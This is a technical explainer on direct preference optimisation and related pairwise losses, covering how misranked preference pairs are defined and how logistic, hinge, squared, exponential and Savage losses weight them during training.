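# How pairwise preference losses handle misranked training pairs

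## How preference pairs become a training loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as better. Training raises the probability of that response relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a second network to score responses and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. The many variants that followed learn from the same kind of pair.

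Chen, Malladi and colleagues found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) that the model often misranks a pair at the start of training, giving the worse response the higher probability. Losses differ in how strongly they push the model to correct such pairs, and researchers disagree about how strong that push should be.

DPO is still in use, mostly as a middle stage of training. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models, describes supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers), then DPO on 200,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 66.2% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition after the first stage, 70.7% after DPO and 72.5% after reinforcement learning. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) gave a small model for mathematics a much shorter DPO stage of 140 updates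 with 128 pairs each. One reason to keep using DPO is that, according to *Thomson* (2026), another model report, teaching things like output format takes fewer resources with preference data than with reinforcement learning.

### The probability of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

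$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. To compute the sum, one runs the model over the finished text and reads off the probability of each token. The model doesn't generate any text, so a policy can score a response that it would almost never produce.

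A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which is above zero, so long responses tend to score low. Suppose a model gives every token a probability of one half. A 200-token response then has a log-probability of about −139, and a 250-token response about −173. The longer response is $2^{50}$ (roughly a million billion) times less probable, even though each token is equally probable in both. This matters for preference pairs because, as Chen and colleagues note, the preferred response is usually longer. Dividing the log-probability by length removes the effect, but they add that it is unclear how to sample text from the length-normalised probabilities.

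### Where the pairs come from

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic's researchers collected the dataset now known as HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. Workers could also rate the strength of their preference. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a mild preference and an overwhelming one look the same in the data. The researchers' judgements agreed with the crowdworkers' only about 63% of the time.

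An AI judge is cheaper than human annotators. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 scored four responses to each of 63,967 instructions on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Those scores yield about 340,000 pairs. The preference data for the *Olmo 3* reasoning models involved no judge. A large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote every preferred response, and a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote every rejected response. The pairs were labeled on the assumption that the large model answers better. Prignano and colleagues took their pairs from the mathematical part of the Olmo 3 data.

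Chen and colleagues observe that most public datasets rely on a single rater for each pair or publish only the majority's choice. People who train on these datasets therefore seldom know whether 51% or 99% of raters would have agreed with a label. Some labels are also plainly wrong.

In the usual notation, $y_w$ is the preferred response (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually produced by supervised fine-tuning. The policy $\pi_\theta$ starts from the same weights and moves away from them during training. In the original recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model generates both responses in each pair. When the pairs come from a public dataset instead, they suggest first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using the result as the reference.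 Even then, the policy often has to rank two responses that it did not generate.

### From labels to rewards

Turning labels into a loss takes an assumption about how raters choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assigns each response a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between the two scores:

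$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, a property that the derivation of DPO depends on.

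RLHF puts the assumption to work directly. Its developers take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train this *reward model* $r_\phi$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset. A pair that the reward model orders correctly by 3 points costs about 0.05. If it has the pair wrong by 3 points, the cost is about 3.05.

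### From rewards to DPO

With a reward in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second penalizes drift from the reference model, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses; it is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Without a penalty, the policy could start producing strange responses on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

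This problem has an exact solution. Put both terms under one average, divide by $-\beta$, and the task becomes to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

The reward can move into the denominator of the fraction, which then reads $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Over all possible responses these values do not in general add up to 1, so divide them by their sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and name the result:

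$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

For each prompt $x$, we now minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi=\pi^*$, the optimal policy is $\pi^*$. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

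Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could possibly write, and nobody can compute that cheaply. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by trial and error, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Rafailov and colleagues instead read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

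The awkward sum is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only their difference. The term cancels. What remains is a formula for the raters' choices that contains no reward at all, only the probabilities of two responses under two models. The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$. The scaled log-ratio that now stands in for the reward has a name, the *implicit reward*:

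$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Making the observed labels as probable as possible then means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward-model loss with a log-ratio where the network's score used to be.

The difference between the two implicit rewards is the *reward margin*, $m=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$, and the loss on a single pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. To lower this loss, training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, by an amount that depends on the current margin.

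The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every implicit reward and every margin is zero at the first step. The loss therefore starts at $\log 2\approx 0.69$ on every pair, whether the model already ranks the two responses correctly or gives the preferred one a much lower probability.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the log-ratios in this change of variables can express any reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. They do not prove that $\pi^*$ gives the preferred response the higher probability, and it need not. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) base their critique on this point in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, arguing that the two methods are equivalent only where the RLHF optimum already orders the pairs as the labels do. The algebra above holds in either case because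 it involves only reward differences, but whether the optimum agrees with the label depends on the reference model.

### What β does

Compare two responses under $\pi^*$ and the normaliser cancels once more:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

At the optimum, the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one are the reference model's odds multiplied by the exponential of the reward difference divided by $\beta$. If the preferred response's reward is one point higher, its odds grow by a factor of 2.7 with $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 with $\beta=0.1$. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the optimum closer to the reference model.

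The loss multiplies the log-ratios by $\beta$, so with a larger $\beta$, a smaller change in log-probability is enough to reach the same margin. To reach a margin of 3, the policy must move the log-ratio between the two responses by 30 when $\beta=0.1$, but only by 6 when $\beta=0.5$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

Values of $\beta$ from different papers are comparable only if the losses measure log-probability in the same way. Standard DPO sums the log-ratios over the tokens of a response, while Prignano and colleagues average them. Their setting of $\beta=5$ would seem extremely conservative in standard DPO, but for two responses of 5,000 tokens each, it corresponds to a standard $\beta$ of 0.001.

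### Win rates

The loss is computed on responses already in a dataset, but users see responses the model generates. Researchers usually evaluate these by *win rate*, which is how often a judge, human or AI, prefers the model's answer to a comparison model's answer or a fixed reference answer. With GPT-4 as the judge, Rafailov and colleagues found that summaries from a DPO model beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On one set of comparisons, humans agreed with GPT-4 on 67 to 70% of verdicts, depending on the wording of its instructions, and with each other on 65%. A GPT-4 verdict was therefore about as informative as a second person's opinion, and a single verdict is quite noisy.

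Papers on DPO often use two benchmarks of this kind. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote itself. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 500 difficult user prompts with a baseline model's answers, judging each pair in both orders.

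AI judges favour long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked one model for concise answers and then for detailed ones, and its win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. They fitted a regression to estimate the win rate at equal length, which narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. Papers usually report this corrected figure as the "LC" win rate. In *Olmo 3*, DPO raised it from 69.1% to 78.6% for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The longest run of reinforcement learning afterwards returned it to 69.1%, while the AIME 2025 score rose to 78.1%.

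## Three meanings of "misranked"

Papers on preference training use "misranked" for three things. A pair is *likelihood-misranked* if the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. It is *reward-misranked* if its reward margin is negative, meaning the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one are lower under the policy than under the reference model. It is *mislabelled* if its label contradicts the true preference. A pair can meet any one of these definitions without meeting the others, so a finding about one kind of misranked pair may not hold for another.

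### Likelihood order and reward order

Let $s$ be the policy's log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one:

$$s=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

A pair is likelihood-misranked when $s$ is negative. For the reference model it is convenient to subtract the other way round, which gives the *reference gap*:

$$c=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

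The gap is positive when the reference model has the order wrong. The reward margin compares the two models on each response and then subtracts. As Chen and colleagues do, one can group the same four log-probabilities by model instead. The policy's two then make up $s$, and the reference model's two make up $c$:

$$m=\beta\,(s+c)$$

The likelihood order depends on the sign of $s$, and the reward order on the sign of $s+c$. The two disagree whenever $s$ lies between 0 and $-c$.

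Take a pair with $\beta=0.1$ to which the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −120 (preferred) and −100 (rejected). The reference gap is 20, so the rejected response starts out about 485 million times as probable as the preferred one. After some training, the policy's log-probabilities are −112 and −104. Now $s=-8$ and

$$m=0.1\times(-8+20)=1.2$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 1.2 corresponds to a 77% probability that a rater would choose the preferred response, so the pair is ranked correctly by reward. Yet the rejected response is still about 3,000 times as probable as the preferred one. Training has closed 12 units of the original 20-unit gap in log-probability, and the margin depends only on those 12.

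A pair can also be reward-misranked even though the policy orders it correctly by likelihood. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −120, and training on other pairs shrinks that lead from 20 to 8. The preferred response is still more likely under the policy, but the margin is $0.1\times(8-20)=-1.2$.

Neither order depends on how probable the responses are in absolute terms. If the policy in the first example had ended at −130 and −122, $s$ and $m$ would be the same, although the preferred response would have become 22,000 times less probable than before training. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for the widely used TRL training library, DPO typically widens the margin by suppressing rejected responses more than by raising preferred ones. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point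 Preference Learning* (2026) found that, across 16 DPO configurations for training agents, the sign of the preferred response's own implicit reward was a better guide for choosing which checkpoint to keep than the margin or the accuracy.

### The first step of training

At the first step the policy is a copy of the reference model, so $s=-c$ and every margin is zero. The example pair has $s=-20$ and $c=20$. No pair is reward-misranked at this point, however badly the reference model orders it. A pair becomes reward-misranked only if training lowers the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

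Hugging Face's TRL, a standard library for DPO, uses the initial policy as the reference unless the user supplies another model. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) ran TRL through a second package, LLaMA-Factory, and confirms that the reference in its experiments was a frozen copy of the policy from the start of DPO.

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, deliberately break the rule. They train a model, then train again from the original weights with the finished model as the reference. Suppose the first run took the example pair to −112 and −104. In the second run the reference gap is 8, while the policy is back at −120 and −100, so the margin starts at $0.1\times(-20+8)=-1.2$. If both runs use DPO with the same $\beta$, each pair's starting margin in the second run is its final margin from the first with the sign reversed. Every pair that the first run improved therefore begins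 the second as reward-misranked, solely because the reference model has changed.

### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Each order has its own accuracy metric. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs whose preferred response has the higher probability under the policy ($s>0$). *Reward accuracy* is the share of pairs with a positive reward margin ($m>0$). After some training, the example pair counts as wrong for ranking accuracy but correct for reward accuracy.

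Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy the more important of the two in practice, because a deployed model samples text from the policy and not from the ratio of policy to reference. That is a fair point, but the order of two responses' probabilities is at best evidence about what the model tends to write. A response with a log-probability of −112 has a chance of about 1 in $10^{48}$ of appearing, so users will never see either response in the example, whichever is more probable. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study how training works and do not recommend it as a measure of quality.

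Training libraries usually log reward accuracy. Hugging Face defines TRL's "rewards/accuracies" metric as the proportion of examples in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* likewise defines its logged "accuracy" as that of the implicit reward model. TRL also logs the average log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, but these averages don't determine ranking accuracy, because a single very long preferred response can pull the preferred average below the rejected one even if the policy orders most pairs correctly. Calculating ranking accuracy requires comparing the two log-probabilities within each pair.

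How ties are counted matters at the first step, when the two rewards in every pair are equal. Hugging Face's definition requires a strictly higher reward for the preferred response, so reward accuracy should start at 0%. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives ties half credit, which makes the same untrained model 50% accurate. Chen and colleagues count ties as correct in their definition of ranking accuracy, and applying that convention to rewards would give 100%. An early rise in logged reward accuracy may therefore reflect little more than tiny changes in reward that break ties in the right direction.

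There is a theoretical reason to expect DPO to improve reward accuracy in particular. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study it under the name "contextual preference accuracy", measured over the whole population of comparisons. They show that

$$\text{best possible accuracy}-\text{accuracy}\;\le\;\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\text{loss}-\text{lowest possible loss}}$$

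If the average loss is within 0.005 of its minimum, reward accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the best achievable. That minimum is over all possible ways of predicting preferences, including some that no DPO policy can express. The bound does not apply to ranking accuracy. Wills and colleagues point out that a policy can improve the odds of the preferred response relative to the reference model and still give it a lower probability than the rejected one, as in the example.

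### When the label is wrong

The best possible accuracy in that bound is usually below 100% because raters disagree. Wills and colleagues write $\eta$ for the probability that a rater prefers one response to another. By this definition, a pair is mislabelled if $\eta(x,y_w,y_l)$ is below one half, meaning most raters would have chosen the response marked as rejected.

Pairs can be mislabelled even when raters are careful. Suppose 70% of raters would prefer response A to response B. If a single rater labels the pair, the label will be backwards 30% of the time, even though the rater reported a sincere preference. Taking the majority vote of three independent raters only reduces the error rate to about 22%. For such pairs, no predictor can agree with more than 70% of individual judgements on average.

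Whether a pair is mislabelled does not depend on the policy, the reference model or $\beta$, and the other two senses both take the label as given. The log-probabilities in the example are the same whether or not the pair is mislabelled, but if it is, the reference model ranked the two responses correctly from the start, and the margin of 1.2 measures how far training has pushed the policy in the wrong direction.

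### What length does to the order

A preferred response can be likelihood-misranked merely because it is long, since log-probabilities add up over tokens. Suppose the preferred response in the example pair has 60 tokens and the rejected one has 40. The reference model's log-probabilities of −120 and −100 then average −2.0 and −2.5 per token, so the preferred response ranks higher by average. Chen and colleagues scored four preference-tuned models both ways on the same human-labelled comparisons. Ranking accuracy was 53–54% with length-normalised probabilities and 40–42% with raw ones.

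Length affects the DPO margin less, because a long response has a low log-probability under both models and most of that cancels in the log-ratio. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), a variant of DPO, has no reference model to provide this cancellation, so Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) define the reward as $\beta$ times the *average* log-probability per token. The reward order is then identical to the length-normalised likelihood order, and a pair can be reward-misranked under SimPO before training. Meng and colleagues' finding that SimPO has higher reward accuracy than DPO therefore compares the order of average log-probabilities in one model with the order of log-ratios in the other.

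A loss can also average log-probabilities over tokens and keep the reference model, as Prignano and colleagues do and Hugging Face's library allows. The identity $m=\beta(s+c)$ still holds, with averages in place of sums in both $s$ and $c$, but the sign of the margin can change. If training raises the log-probability of a 60-token preferred response by 6 and that of a 40-token rejected response by 5, the summed margin is positive. Per token, the gains are 0.100 and 0.125, so the averaged margin is negative.

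Summing log-probabilities favours short responses, whereas averaging them tends to favour long ones. On held-out responses, Meng and colleagues found that average log-probability rose with length, with a rank correlation of 0.34 for the SimPO model and 0.59 for the DPO model. Part of the reason is probably that early tokens have much lower log-probabilities than later ones, as Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) documented in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. If the first 20 tokens of any response have a log-probability of −3 each and all later tokens −1, a 40-token response averages −2.0 and a 100-token response −1.4, because the longer one spreads its improbable opening over more tokens.

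Xiao and colleagues remove the length difference itself by cutting the longer response to the length of the shorter one before training with DPO or SimPO. Truncating a preferred response could make it worse than the rejected one. To check, they had a model complete the truncated responses and scored the results with a reward model. The original order held in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, so by the reward model's scores, truncation reversed the order in the other 1.5% to 8.6%.

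### How often the two orders disagree

In 2024, Meng and colleagues examined UltraFeedback pairs that a DPO model had trained on. In almost half of the pairs with a positive DPO margin, the model still gave the preferred response a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one.

Their count uses average log-probabilities, so it does not give the share of pairs that are likelihood-misranked as defined above. The disagreement would probably be larger with summed log-probabilities, since preferred responses tend to be longer and Chen and colleagues report lower raw accuracies than normalised ones. The figure also comes from a single kind of training run and would vary with $\beta$, the dataset and the length of training.

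### Where papers switch senses

The two orders disagree often enough that it matters which one a paper means, and several papers switch between them without saying so. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a loss that puts less weight on misranked pairs, and it motivates this with Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO seldom corrects a wrong order. It describes the errors as "incorrect preference rankings made by the implicit reward model prior to training". Under standard DPO, however, every margin is zero before training, so the implicit reward model ranks nothing. Chen and colleagues measured the likelihood order, whereas the new loss sets its weights by the reward margin. It would treat the example pair, with a margin of 1.2, as correctly ranked, while Chen and colleagues would count it as uncorrected. This does not affect *FocalPO*'s benchmark results, but the evidence it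 cites concerns a different set of pairs from the one its loss down-weights.

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, argue for the opposite approach, pushing harder on misranked pairs, but they too shift between meanings of ranking. Their introduction refers to the ranking accuracy of an implicit reward model, while their formal definition compares probabilities under the policy. They also claim that the sign of their ranking score matches the raw likelihood order for the vast majority of DPO-style methods. But their method uses length-normalised scores, for which this claim can fail whenever the two responses differ in length. If the chosen response in the example pair has 60 tokens and the rejected one has 40, the score is positive from the start, although the rejected response is more probable.

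Although Chen and colleagues draw the distinction explicitly, they write elsewhere that DPO "directly optimizes for ranking accuracy". At one point they support this with a result that assumes the reference model already ranks the pair correctly. In that case, a DPO loss of at most 0.6 guarantees that the policy does too. The guarantee fails without that assumption, as the example pair shows. At a margin of 1.2 its loss is 0.26, but the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

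## How much weight each loss gives a misranked pair

Training changes a model's parameters in proportion to the slope of the loss, so a pair's effect on the model depends on how steep the loss is at that pair's current margin. A pair can have a high loss and still have little effect if the loss is nearly flat there.

### The DPO gradient

The DPO loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Since $\sigma'(m)=\sigma(m)\,(1-\sigma(m))$, its slope is

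$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big]=-\frac{\sigma'(m)}{\sigma(m)}=-(1-\sigma(m))=-\sigma(-m)$$

The margin is $m=\beta(s+c)$, and the reference gap $c$ stays fixed during training, so the gradient of $m$ is just $\beta$ times the gradient of $s$. Multiplying the two gives the gradient for the pair:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

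The bracket is the direction in parameter space that raises the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the *pair weight*. It equals the probability that the Bradley–Terry model, fed with the implicit rewards, assigns to the opposite label. Rafailov and colleagues annotate it "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong". (The derivation in their appendix swaps the two responses in its first line and arrives at $\sigma(m)$. The formula in their main text is the correct one.)

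| Reward margin $m$ | Change in log-odds of the preferred response since the start, at $\beta=0.1$ | Pair weight $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −40 | 0.98 |
| −2 | −20 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | +20 | 0.12 |
| 4 | +40 | 0.02 |

Every margin is zero at DPO's first step, so all pairs start with a weight of 0.50. The example pair from the previous section, whose rejected response is 485 million times as probable as the preferred one, gets the same weight as a pair with those odds reversed. DPO gives extra weight only to reward-misranked pairs, and there are none at the first step.

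Later in training, DPO can give a correctly ranked pair more weight than a misranked one, which is the wrong priority if the aim is to correct the likelihood order. When the example pair has reached a margin of 1.2, its weight is 0.23, although its likelihood order is still wrong. The pair whose lead slipped from 20 to 8, and whose likelihood order is therefore still right, has a margin of −1.2 and a weight of 0.77, more than three times as large. Deng and colleagues begin their case for a different margin with this problem.

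The weight can shrink towards zero, but it can never exceed 1, which is twice its starting value. To reach 0.88 at $\beta=0.1$, the pair's log-odds would have to fall by 20, and that fall would have to come from training on other pairs. The differences in weight that develop during a run probably arise mostly because improved pairs lose weight, while few pairs gain much.

### Other losses on the same margin

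The change of variables behind DPO does not require the logistic function. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, point out that telling the preferred response from the rejected one is a binary classification problem, for which statisticians already had many loss functions. Applying any of these to the reward margin $m$ gives a preference loss $f(m)$. Its gradient has the same form as DPO's, with $-f'(m)$ as the pair weight.

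Tang and colleagues require $f'(0)<0$ so that the first step goes in the right direction. Every margin is zero at that step, so every pair has the same weight, $-f'(0)$, and no loss in the family initially gives likelihood-misranked pairs extra weight. If $f$ is convex, its slope never decreases as $m$ grows, so the weight never increases. A reward-misranked pair therefore weighs at least as much as a correctly ranked one.

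The loss determines how much more weight a misranked pair gets. The table divides each weight by its value at zero margin, because a change in the learning rate can offset a constant factor.

| Loss | $f(m)$ | Pair weight | $m=-4$ | $-2$ | $0$ | $2$ | $4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | $\sigma(-m)$ | 1.96 | 1.76 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | 1 if $m<1$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
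| Squared (IPO) | $(m-1)^2$ | $2(1-m)$ | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | $e^{-m}$ | 54.6 | 7.4 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{m})^2$ | $2\,\sigma(-m)^2\,\sigma(m)$ | 0.14 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

The hinge loss, which comes from support vector machines, gives full weight to every pair below the target margin and none to pairs above it, so a badly misranked pair gets the same weight as a pair at zero. Hugging Face's library offers it as an alternative to the default logistic loss, with $\beta$ as the reciprocal of the required gain in log-odds. At $\beta=0.1$, a pair stops receiving weight once it has gained 10. The example pair has gained 12, so it would receive none.

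Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced the squared loss for preference pairs. Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), minimises

$$\Big(s+c-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

which matches the squared loss in the table, up to a constant factor, when $\beta=2\tau$. Chen and colleagues describe it as a regression: it pulls every pair towards the same fixed gain over the reference model. The weight of a reward-misranked pair grows in proportion to its distance from the target, without limit. Past the target the weight turns negative, and training lowers the preferred response's odds again. With the target at 10, IPO would push the example pair back by 2, even though the rejected response is still the more probable one.

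The exponential loss underlies AdaBoost, an algorithm from the 1990s that combines many weak classifiers. Tang and colleagues knew of no existing preference method that used it. The weight it gives a misranked pair has no upper limit and grows much faster than IPO's as the margin falls. A single pair at a margin of −4 gets as much weight as 403 pairs at a margin of 2, even if its label is wrong. Under DPO, it gets as much weight as about 8.

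The Savage loss gives badly misranked pairs less weight than mildly misranked ones. Tang and colleagues list it among the convex losses, but it is convex only above a margin of about −0.69. Its weight peaks there and falls as the margin drops further, so a pair at −4 gets about a seventh of the weight it would get at 0. FocalPO, proposed by Liu and colleagues, has a similar bell-shaped weight.

### Once a pair is right

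The losses differ as much on correctly ranked pairs as on misranked ones. The hinge loss gives a correctly ranked pair no weight once its margin reaches the target, while the squared loss pushes larger margins back down to the target. Under the logistic and exponential losses, the weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training can always lower the loss by widening the margin.

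Tang and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a toy problem that has three possible responses. The first always beats the other two, the second always beats the third, and the reference model gives all three the same probability. Under the logistic loss, training keeps raising the first response's probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. Under the hinge and squared losses, training stops raising it well before the policy becomes deterministic.

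Tang and colleagues expect the logistic loss to behave reasonably in practice, because people seldom all agree on a pair. If 70% of the labels on a pair favour one response and 30% favour the other, their gradients cancel at a margin $m$ of about 0.85, where $\sigma(m)=0.7$. This argument is weaker for datasets with one label per pair, because no pair has conflicting labels. Only disagreement among similar pairs, or the end of training, then limits the margin.

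### Does the shape of the weight matter?

One theoretical argument favors putting more weight on badly misranked pairs than DPO does. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) proves that, for model classes like neural networks, a low value of any standard loss gives no useful guarantee that the model orders most pairs correctly. This is because a model can score two similar responses almost equally, which brings its loss close to the best it can achieve on that pair even if it orders them wrongly. Requiring a minimum margin restores a guarantee. For models of limited capacity, the guarantee is better with losses that grow faster on misranked pairs, such as the squared loss or a cubed hinge, than with the logistic loss. These guarantees only bound ranking error, and a better bound doesn't by itself mean that the model will write better text.

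Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with each loss over a range of $\beta$ values for 20,000 steps. Every 2,000 steps, they evaluated the models using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. The best win rates were similar for all the losses, and the models reached them at a similar distance from the starting model. The exponential loss did slightly better, but Tang and colleagues say the difference may not be statistically significant. In a second comparison, with the language model PaLM 2 judging 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of $\beta$ mattered more than the choice of loss.

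At a margin of −4, the exponential loss gives a pair 28 times as much relative weight as the logistic loss. Yet the two losses produced similar win rates, which suggests either that few pairs reach such margins or that the extra weight on them does little to improve the summaries. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, because they measured win rates and not whether individual pairs were ranked correctly.

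Close to zero, the losses are in any case harder to tell apart. For small margins, the weight is approximately

$$-f'(0)-f''(0)\,m$$

so two losses behave alike if $\beta$ compensates for the difference in $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$. This ratio is ½ for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss. DPO with $\beta=0.2$ thus starts out much like the squared loss with $\beta=0.1$. In the experiments the squared loss did indeed do best at a smaller $\beta$, about 1, against about 10 for most of the others. But the exponential loss also has a ratio of 1, and its best $\beta$ was nearer to the logistic loss's. What probably separates it from the squared loss is its behaviour on pairs that are already right, where it keeps pushing and the squared loss pulls back.

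### Losses without a reference model

A loss can respond to the likelihood order from the first step if it drops the reference model. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, apply the hinge directly to the policy's log-probabilities. The name stands for sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback. In the notation used here, their loss is

$$\max(0,\;\delta-s)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}}\mid x)$$

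The pair weight is 1 while $s<\delta$ and 0 afterwards. Zhao and colleagues set $\delta=1$, so the weight drops to 0 when the preferred response is about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. The second term keeps the policy near its starting point by training it to imitate a target summary, either human-written or the best of the model's own samples. This term still applies after the pair weight reaches 0.

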